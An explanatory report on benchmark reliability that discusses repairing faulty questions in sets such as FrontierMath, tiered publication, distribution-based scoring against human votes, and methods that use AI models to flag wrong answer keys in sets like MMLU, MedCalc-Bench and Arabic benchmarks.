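Disputed questions are easier to repair in mathematics because reviewers can often recompute the answer. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a full human review, Epoch AI released a revised set in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

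| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the revision | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems after the revision | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI saved 135 of the 147 faulty problems, or 92%. Zhai and colleagues repaired 62% of the questions that failed their first stage, though many of those may not have been faulty. But even in mathematics, the hardest problems were the most difficult to save. Epoch AI removed 37% of the faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 4% in Tiers 1–3, and Tier 4 shrank by 14% as a result.

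Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all models' scores rose after the repairs while their rankings stayed similar. On the repaired set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If every faulty problem in the old Tiers 1–3 had a wrong key, a model that solved every problem would have scored about 57%. The errors had made the set look much further from solved than it was. Fable 5's Tier 4 score implies that it missed only about five of the 41 private problems, which leaves little room to separate stronger models.

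Outsiders can check little of this work because Epoch AI has published only twelve of the FrontierMath problems. Keeping the rest private helps prevent models from training on them, but users must rely on Epoch AI to find and correct mistakes. Epoch AI also discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Repairs also make old and new scores hard to compare. The work needed to update a score depends on which part of the question was wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two smaller corrections. In one, the automatic grader was at fault, so Epoch AI could regrade the answers it had already collected. In the other, the problem itself was wrong and models had to try the new wording, so Epoch AI reran only those that had scored above 10% on the tier. That saved money with little loss of accuracy, since one problem was worth about two points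 and weaker models were unlikely to solve it. After a revision of 42% of the problems, a fair comparison requires rerunning every model on most of the set.

### Publishing questions in tiers

A builder can still publish questions that remain doubtful after a second vote or an attempted repair, as long as they stay separate from a strict set used for headline scores. Zhai and colleagues did this with their 689 uncertain questions. They labelled each one with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, so that a specialist can find the relevant questions without rereading the whole exam.

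Tiers also make the remaining uncertainty easier to express. Suppose a model scores 60% on the 1,811 questions that Zhai and colleagues certified. If experts later settled every uncertain question, its score on the full exam could be anywhere from 43%, if it had got none of them right, to 71%, if it had got them all right. The extremes are unlikely, but the range shows how much of the exam the 60% score leaves out.

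The builder of a set like CulturalBench can already sort its questions into tiers, because each one comes with a vote tally. The table does this for the invented pool of 700 clear and 300 contested questions. The last column gives the score of a model that correctly answers 90% of the clear questions and 50% of the contested ones.

| Votes for the leading answer | Questions | Contested share | Model's score |
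|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 437 | 5% | 88% |
| 4 | 307 | 25% | 80% |
| 3 | 155 | 67% | 63% |
| 0–2 | 101 | 94% | Not scored |

A builder who requires four votes would publish the top two rows as one set and delete the rest. Publishing all four rows requires no extra votes. It lets users choose a different threshold and gives other researchers 51 clear questions with three votes that might be worth saving. The bottom row has no score because the votes don't provide a reliable answer key.

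*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports results in a similar way. Five people rated each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The paper compares an AI judge's ratings with the most common human rating. On a two-way scale, the judge scored 0.80 where three or four people had agreed and about 0.76 where only two had, which the paper takes as a sign that human disagreement measures difficulty. But that gap is small, and people's own agreement fell much further, from 0.69 to 0.47. A model can therefore seem almost as reliable on disputed items, even though there is less reason to trust the answers it is marked against.

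Labels can also describe whole sets. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced Benchmark Reviews, an Epoch AI project that audits benchmarks and publishes information about their quality. These reviews should help users choose between sets, but users still need labels on individual questions to decide which ones to leave out of a score.

The main weakness of tiers is that people may ignore all but the top one. The regional and contested questions would then have no effect on how anyone judges a model. Developers could also quote whichever tier suits them, and readers might not notice. CulturalBench scores already cause this confusion, since reports don't always make clear whether a score is for the Easy or the Hard form. The builder can reduce the problem by giving each tier a distinct name and recommending one way of reporting them together.

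### Scoring against the spread of answers

All of these are still ways to find a single answer key. For a disputed question, the builder could instead record how people's answers split and test whether a model's answers split the same way. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a study of models that predict human disagreement, distinguishes three ways to record the votes. The builder can keep only the majority answer, keep each annotator's answer, or turn the votes into a "soft label" that gives each answer a share.

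*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the case for soft labels in training. When people disagree systematically, their combined votes are a much better estimate of how the population would answer than any one vote. The same reasoning applies to testing, though a test also needs a way to turn the comparison into a score. A simple one is

score = 1 − ½ Σ |*hₖ* − *mₖ*|

Here *hₖ* is the share of people who chose option *k*, *mₖ* is the share of the model's answers that were option *k*, and the sum covers all the options. A score of 1 means the shares match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap.

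Suppose many Singaporeans each name the one object they most often use to reserve a seat, and three models answer the same question many times:

| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 60% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Book | 30% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Umbrella | 10% | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Score | | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

For Model B, the differences are 10, 10 and 0 points. Half their sum is 10 points, so the score is 0.90. An ordinary test would give Models A and B full credit, because both answer "tissue" most often. The new score is higher for Model B, whose answers reflect that many people use books.

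Model C's answers vary about as much as the people's, but it most often picks the wrong object. A measure of only the amount of disagreement would miss this. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) illustrates the problem using yes-or-no questions. If a share *p* of people answer yes, their disagreement is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 whether 20% or 80% say yes. A model could therefore predict the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority answer.

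The paper recommends measuring how closely a model's predicted split matches people's actual split, but only as an additional measure. Suppose people split 50–50 on one question and 90–10 on another, and a model predicts 70–30 for both. Its predictions are only 20 points off each time, but they don't show which question is disputed.

Models do not yet seem to reproduce human disagreement well. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research that found only a partial match between the spread of models' answers and the spread of people's, and the match varied by model. The result may also depend on whether researchers sample many answers, read the probabilities the model assigns, or ask it to estimate the percentage for each answer.

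#### Comparing one answer with every vote

Another approach is to compare the model's single answer with each person's vote. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) tests AI judges that choose the better of two answers or call a tie. Five people gave verdicts on 120 pairs, and the paper scores each judge against all 600 verdicts. Most of the disagreements were between a tie and a clear preference, so a majority vote would have hidden many cases where people thought the answers were close.

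This method is easy to apply, but it doesn't reward a model for reflecting the range of opinion. In the Singapore example, a model that always answers "tissue" matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while a model that gives each answer as often as people do matches only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The best strategy is therefore still to give the most popular answer every time. The maximum score also falls as disagreement rises, so 60%, the maximum for this question, isn't a poor result.

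The researchers kept five of the six original annotators, leaving out one who agreed with the others less (0.49) than they agreed among themselves (0.56). That person may have been careless, but the same rule could exclude someone with a consistent minority view, which is the sort of disagreement this method is supposed to keep.

#### CulturalBench's trial

Chiu and colleagues tried a distribution-based evaluation on CulturalBench. They calculated the probability GPT-4o assigned to its answers on the 6,784 true-or-false questions in the benchmark's Hard form. That probability was above 90% for about 92% of the questions and exactly 100% for 65%. Because models rarely express uncertainty even when they are wrong, Chiu and colleagues concluded that a distribution-based score might not meaningfully change their findings, and they kept the ordinary score.

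The trial shows that GPT-4o was overconfident, but it is weak evidence against the method. A distribution-based score would penalise a model for placing all its probability on one answer when people are divided, and a model with less extreme probabilities might overtake GPT-4o. Testing this would require comparing several models.

The questions were also a poor choice for the trial because each had already passed the vote, which often left little disagreement for a model to reproduce. The more than 1,300 questions that failed would have been a much better test.

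#### Five votes are too few

Those failed questions have only five votes each, enough to show that people disagree but too few to measure how common each answer is. If 60% of the population would say "tissue", the share who say it in a sample of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points in a sample of 100.

The error limits how high a model can score. If the true shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, a model that reproduces them perfectly would score about 0.77 on average against five randomly chosen people, because five votes rarely fall in the same proportions as the whole population. Against 100 people, it would score about 0.95. Averaging over many questions makes the result more stable but doesn't remove this limit.

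Collecting 100 votes on each of CulturalBench's 3,000 or so candidates would take about 300,000 votes, twenty times as many as the builders collected, and would be impossible in Bangladesh with the platform they used. Collecting five votes on every question and then 95 more on the few hundred that seem contested would need far fewer votes. Pooling the first five votes with the new ones would bias the result slightly, since the builders would have chosen those questions because the first five voters disagreed.

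### Scoring against a named group

People sometimes disagree on a question because they belong to groups with different habits. Suppose 80% of office workers and 30% of students in Singapore use tissues to reserve a seat, and the rest use books. In a population with equal numbers of each group, 55% use tissues. The four-vote rule would accept "tissue" as the answer only about 26% of the time.

The builder could instead ask separate questions about office workers and students. "Tissue" would pass about 74% of the time with five office workers voting, and "book" would pass about 53% of the time with five students. The two questions would have different answer keys, so a model that always answered "tissue" would get only the office-worker question right.

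Large surveys can do this with far more than five people. Chiu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Durmus and colleagues, who used the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys to measure how well models represent people's opinions. National surveys like these often include a thousand or more people per country, which is enough to estimate how answers are divided within a country and sometimes within its larger groups. However, Chiu and colleagues note that surveys cover a limited range of cultural subjects. They are unlikely to include a question about how people reserve a seat at lunch, for example.

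A builder who wants to cover everyday subjects and keep a separate answer key for each group must collect votes from every group. Using four groups of five voters would raise CulturalBench's total from about 15,000 votes to 60,000, and five votes would still describe each group only roughly. The builder also has to choose the right groups. In DICES, recorded demographics did little to predict chatbot safety ratings, so separate keys by age or ethnicity would have added cost without explaining much of the disagreement.

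Group keys can also encourage stereotypes. If 70% of students use books, a key that lists only "book" leaves out the other 30%, just as a national key leaves out regional customs. Recording the shares within each group would avoid this, but it would require many more voters.

### Popular answers can be wrong

A score based on people's answers measures how well a model predicts those answers. For a question about what people consider polite, that may be all the builder wants, because politeness consists largely of what people do and think. But the recorded shares for each answer also include careless mistakes, like the labels that Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators rejected on review.

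The problem is more serious when the question has an answer that people can get wrong. For example, official records can show at what age Germans usually marry. If 30% of German voters named the wrong age range, a model would need to give that wrong answer 30% of the time to earn a perfect score. A model that always gave the correct answer would score only 0.70. For such questions, the builder should use the records as the answer key and keep the votes as evidence of what people believe.

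## Can AI models find the faulty questions?

Expert checking is slow and expensive, so some builders first use AI models to pick out the questions people should check. Precision, the share of flagged questions that are faulty, is fairly easy to measure because it only requires reading the flagged questions. Recall, the share of faulty questions that get flagged, is harder to measure because it requires knowing about the faults that the method missed.

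### When models agree against the key

If a dozen strong models choose the same answer and the answer key lists another, either the models share a mistake or the key is wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied this idea to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 of the questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key.

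Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Even if the key is right in all six unresolved cases, precision is 91%. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The key's answer was that both fall. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook answer because GDP counts only domestic production.

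Recall was much lower. Experts had already corrected 85 of the 5,406 keys for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which produced the revised set MMLU-Redux. The 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those 85 keys (40%), so a builder who relied on unanimity would have missed 51 known errors.

The experts' list was incomplete too, since it lacked 29 of the 63 wrong keys. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives a rough total here. If the experts had reviewed all 5,406 questions, and the two searches missed errors independently, there would be about 85 × 63 / 34, or 158, wrong keys. The searches found 114 between them, which would leave about 44 undetected. The true number is probably higher, because errors that are easy for experts to spot are probably easy for models too.

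The estimated 158 wrong keys make up 2.9% of the questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimates a much higher error rate for MMLU, 6.49% of questions, but its figure also includes other faults, such as missing context. Models are unlikely to agree on one answer when a question lacks the information needed to solve it, so unanimous answers mainly reveal wrong keys.

A looser rule would find more of the faulty questions but raise more false alarms. If each of 12 models independently has a 93% chance of giving the true answer to a question with a wrong key, all 12 will do so only 42% of the time, but at least ten will do so 95% of the time. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, at least eight of 12 models gave the same non-key answer to 94 questions that all 12 had missed. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the keys without seeing the models' answers, and a second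 reviewer tried to defend every key it had flagged. The objections stood for 59 of the 94 questions, or 63%. Clinicians have not yet confirmed those verdicts.

When models get a question wrong without agreeing on another answer, their failure is weaker evidence that the question is faulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) took three statistics exams and hand-checked the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys, both in a high school exam. The others were hard, depended on images or referred to earlier questions that the models could not see.

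Models can also agree on a mistake because they learned from the same faulty text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions whose answers had changed when officials corrected a published document. All five models gave the corrected answer on six questions and the old, wrong answer on three. For example, all five answered that a particular test for plastic food packaging was optional under EU rules, although the corrected text makes it mandatory. A builder who treated the five models' agreement as proof would have replaced three correct keys with wrong ones. Unanimous models will be wrong less often on an ordinary set, because these questions came from known publishing errors.

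### Questions that don't fit the pattern

Exam designers look for questions that weak candidates answer correctly more often than strong ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* applies the same idea to nine evaluation sets, using recorded answers from 40 to 91 models on each.

Its main statistic is the tetrachoric correlation. Each answer is marked only right or wrong, but we can imagine a hidden score behind it, such as how close the model came to solving the question, and a pass mark above which the answer is right. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the hidden scores on two questions that best fits how many models got both, one or neither right. It assumes the hidden scores follow bell curves.

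In this invented example, 100 models answer a reference question and half get it right. The table compares their results on two other questions.

| | Marked right, of the 50 that passed the reference question | Marked right, of the 50 that failed it | Tetrachoric correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question | 40 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Question with a wrong key | 5 | 20 | −0.57 |

The stronger models mostly answer the second question correctly, so their answers count as wrong under the faulty key. The weaker models more often give the wrong answer that the key lists as correct. The method averages each question's correlations with all the others, and experts check the questions with the lowest averages first.

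This works best if the whole set measures one ability, because every pair of sound questions should then have a positive correlation. A set that covers several skills can have low correlations even when none of its questions are faulty. For example, a model trained on an unusually large amount of Welsh text might do well on Welsh customs and poorly elsewhere. A good question about Wales could then rank near the top of the experts' list.

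The researchers tested the method on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which an earlier human review had judged invalid. The tetrachoric correlation and two related statistics identified the invalid questions faster than simpler measures of disagreement among models did. But the gains soon slowed, and each statistic missed some faulty questions that another identified.

Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of the nine sets. The highest precision in any set was 84%, with 42 of the 50 questions flawed. A random sample of 50 GSM8K questions would include about four of its 88 known invalid ones. Reading 50 questions could find at most 57% of those 88.

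Many of these flaws were also in the grading rather than the questions. On one GSM8K question, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a separate trial, OpenAI's o1 model reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions and identified invalid ones with 98% precision. People judged about 30 of the 100 invalid, but roughly 28 of those had grading problems. Only about one had a wrong answer key and one was ambiguous, so the trial is almost no evidence that o1 can find wrong keys.

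The method also needs results from many models. *Fantastic Bugs* recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because precision rose with both the number and variety of models. That is practical for an old, popular set with a public record of models' answers, but the builder of a new set would have to run all the models first.

### Committees and auditing agents

A builder can ask models to judge the questions directly instead of inferring faults from test results. The evidence that this works depends on how many of the models' judgments people check.

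#### LG-Bench

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LG-Bench*, used a language model to write 13,250 multiple-choice questions from recent papers in medicine, biology and chemistry. Assessment by a committee of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 removed 2,653 questions. Four experts with doctorates removed another 397, leaving 10,200.

The experts reviewed only the questions the committee had marked for human attention and a random sample of the rest, 4,153 in total. After their rejections, the final set had 10,200 questions. The experts had checked 3,756 of these, so verified question coverage is about 37%.

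Of the 397 rejected questions, 214 had little relevance to the field and 136 were on unsuitable topics. Only 47 contained logical or factual errors, which is 1.1% of the questions reviewed. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the committee was very effective at removing errors. The committee may have been effective, but the experts received its reasons along with the questions, which could have made them more likely to agree. The error rate in the random sample alone would be a better measure. The paper reports neither that rate nor any check of whether the 2,653 questions removed earlier were really bad.

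#### The MedCalc audit

MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate medical scores, such as bleeding risk, from patient notes. Its builders used GPT-4 to extract the facts from the notes and computer scripts to calculate the answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the benchmark's 1,047 test questions in three stages.

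First, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each key and the steps behind it five times, and flagged 279 keys (26.6%) at least four times each. One key appeared to rest on a mix-up between haemoglobin and albumin, two different blood measurements. Another came from a script that counted part of a coma score twice.

Next, the same model recalculated every answer without access to the original key. This time, its answers agreed closely enough across runs to produce a new key for 887 questions. The new key differed from the original on 220 questions, and the model marked another 66 as unanswerable from the notes. Together, these make up 27.3% of the test set.

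The two rates are close, but that is weak confirmation because one model produced both, and five runs of Gemini can all misread the same scoring rule. The third stage is therefore much more informative. Three physicians divided up 50 of the most contentious questions and calculated the answers themselves, in most cases without seeing either key. The new keys matched the physicians' answers 74% of the time, while the old keys matched them 20% of the time.

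The audit had clearly found a serious problem, but about a quarter of its replacements on these questions were wrong, judged by the physicians' answers. The physicians could also have made mistakes, since only one answered each question. If 80% of all 286 disputed keys were wrong, as in the physicians' sample, the wrong keys would make up about 22% of the test set. This estimate is rough because the sample came from the largest disagreements.

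Ye and colleagues suggest keeping the unanswerable questions and changing their answer key to "not available". A model would then earn credit for answering that the notes lack the necessary information.

#### The Jais 3 audit

*Jais 3* (2026), a paper on the family of Arabic language models of that name, describes a much larger audit and cites the 6.49% MMLU estimate as one reason for it. The developers started with 69,168 items from 15 Arabic sets and selected those that at least one strong model had missed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then judged each selected item separately. The developers removed an item only if all three models found a problem so serious that the item could not be reliably answered or scored.

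They removed 3,634 items, or 5.3%. The losses ranged from 0.6% of a small cultural set to 18.2% of a medical one. About half of the problems were in the answer key. One key gave NATO 15 members, although it now has 32. Translation had spoiled another question, about how many letters a child writes when copying the alphabet five times. The key was 130, based on the 26 English letters, but an Arabic reader would use 28 and get 140.

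These examples are convincing, but Arabic speakers reviewed only a random sample of the 3,634 removed items, and *Jais 3* does not report how often they agreed with the judges. Without that figure, we can't tell how many of the removed items were sound. Others could check, because the developers have released the judges' reasons for every removal and the full questions for most of the sets.

### How many faults go unseen?

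Song and Park (2026) report the lowest recall figures in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*. They replaced the wrong options in each multiple-choice question with the names of unrelated cities. A model should then find the right answer easily, so if it still fails, the question may be faulty. This raised the average accuracy of three small models on 1,000 MMLU questions from 60% to 99%.

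Song and Park reviewed each of the 30 failures that remained across four sets. Their own method caused 21 of them. For example, if a question asks which item is *not* a mammal, a city name becomes a correct answer. Only the other nine questions seemed to have real faults, including three with wrong answer keys.

To estimate recall, they used 373 MMLU questions that experts had already reviewed. The table compares the results with those of Yue and Vance.

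| Method | Known faults | Faults found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous disagreement among 12 models | 85 | 34 | 40% |
| City names | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| City names plus a model that judges wording | 9 | 4 | 44% |

The last two figures are very uncertain because they are based on only nine known faults. The 95% confidence interval for the 44% runs from about 14% to 79%. The models were also small, and stronger ones might do better. The 40% is more precise, with an interval from about 30% to 51%, but it applies only to wrong answer keys under a strict rule for agreement.

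All three figures also depend on an incomplete list of faults. Yue and Vance found 29 extra errors, which shows that experts can miss wrong keys, and an expert using *Fantastic Bugs* found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that the earlier review had passed.

Many audits can't estimate recall because they never look at the questions that models answer "correctly". The Jais 3 developers acknowledge that their audit can't detect a fault in a question that all the selected models got right. OpenAI's agent-assisted review of SWE-Bench Pro similarly left 445 unflagged tasks unexamined.

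*From Small to Large* includes a small test of this limit. Its auditor saw three groups of questions, mixed together and without labels:

| Group | Questions | Flags that stood |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 models missed the question | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All 12 models answered correctly | 60 | 0 |

The result suggests that questions every model gets right are usually sound, and supports checking the failures first. But with only 60 questions checked, the true error rate among those every model got right could still be about 5%. A set with 2,000 such questions would then contain about 100 undetected errors. The auditor was also an AI model, so it might accept a wrong answer key for the same reason as the other 12 models.

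The middle group shows why a builder should look at disagreements as well as unanimous failures. Of its 60 flagged questions, 39 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed, 15 had an equally good alternative answer, and only four had plainly wrong keys. Ambiguous questions tend to split the models, so a search for questions where every model's answer differs from the key would miss them.

### Can an audit favour the models it uses?

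If auditors check only the questions that one model is marked wrong on, they correct the faulty keys that lower that model's score but leave the ones that raise it. The table compares two equally good models on 100 questions with wrong keys. Each model gives the true answer to 90 questions and the key's wrong answer to the other ten, and the two models' mistakes are independent. The auditors check every question where Model A's answer differs from the key, and they correct the key.

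| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers known | 90 | 90 |
| Score before the audit | 10 | 10 |
| Score after the audit | 100 | 82 |

Model A gets credit for the 90 corrected questions and keeps its undeserved credit for the other ten. Model B answers nine of those ten correctly, but the faulty keys still mark it wrong. In a set of 1,000 questions, this would put Model A 1.8 percentage points ahead, even though the two models are equally accurate.

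*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) revised a set of 1,082 questions about long documents by checking those where one system's confident answer disagreed with the answer key. The audit led to 106 changes, each with published evidence, and many were clear improvements. For instance, one key gave the change in an Amazon allowance as 60.3%, when the allowance had fallen by 60.3%. But Zhang acknowledges that this selection of questions was biased and that the overall error rate remains unmeasured.

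Checking every question that any of several models misses, as the Jais 3 developers did, should greatly reduce the problem. In the example above, if the auditors also checked Model B's misses, only about one of the 100 wrong keys would go undetected, and neither model would have an advantage over the other. A third model whose misses they had not checked would still be at a disadvantage of about 0.2 points in a set of 1,000 questions.

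Using models as judges may cause a different bias, towards questions that suit the way they reason. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 helped to select LG-Bench's questions and then took the test. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Grok-3 scored 85.4%, below the older Grok-2 at 88.3%. But the paper does not compare the three models' scores with their scores on a version selected without them. The model checks used for HLE-Verified raise a similar concern.

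None of these studies measured the bias directly. The physics audit may be an example, since it covered only the questions GPT-5.6-Sol missed and that model then rose past Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the rise could also reflect a real difference between the models that faulty answer keys had hidden. To separate the two explanations, auditors would have to check a random sample of questions and see whether the same models gained as much.

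Removing faulty questions does not always change the ranking much. In *From Small to Large*, dropping all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The order stayed the same, except that the removal separated two models that had been tied.

### Custom, morals and taste

When 12 models give a different answer from the key to an economics question, someone can work out which answer is right. But if all 12 answer that Singaporeans reserve seats with tissues, their agreement may only reflect how often people write about this habit online. Students who reserve seats with books may write about it less. Another model trained on similar text would add little new evidence.

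Models' disagreement with the key is just as hard to interpret. In a set like CulturalBench, whose writers tried to make a model fail, every model may well get a good question wrong even when four out of five local people get it right. If the builder used the models' answers to overrule the key, the set would lose the local knowledge it was meant to test.

Two audits of ArabCulture, a set of questions about everyday life in Arab countries, suggest that the choice of final judge matters. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used two models to screen every question and people to review the flagged ones, and removed seven of 3,482 questions. The three Jais 3 judges removed 73, about ten times as many. On ArabicMMLU, a set of school and professional exam questions, the first audit removed 436 questions and the second removed 765, less than twice as many.

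The larger gap on ArabCulture could mean that native speakers accepted questions that models wrongly flagged as ambiguous. It could also mean that the newer judges found real faults that the older models missed. One of the questions removed for Jais 3 had three equally plausible options and only one keyed answer, which seems like a real fault. Local people would need to review all 73 removed questions to settle the matter.

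Models' failures can still help find questions on which people disagree. Guo examined VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, each with ten human answers. Three people or fewer supported the official answer for 13% of all questions, but for 53% of the questions that every model failed. Identifying which of those failed questions had weakly supported answers still required the human answers, which already existed in this case.

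*Fantastic Bugs* also warns that response patterns may miss cultural ambiguity. The patterns did help the Thai reviewer of ThaiExam find ambiguous questions. According to Stanford AI Lab's account of the work, many of these came from a logical reasoning test whose answers depended on cultural norms. But the models' results only flagged those questions for the reviewer to check.

None of these studies compared models' objections to the answer key for cultural questions with new votes from local people, so this limit remains largely untested. A fair test would mix the questions that models dispute with randomly chosen ones and ask new local voters to answer them all, without telling them which ones the models disputed. Until then, models are better suited to checking the parts of a cultural question that don't depend on custom, such as duplicate options, missing information or a claim about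 the law.
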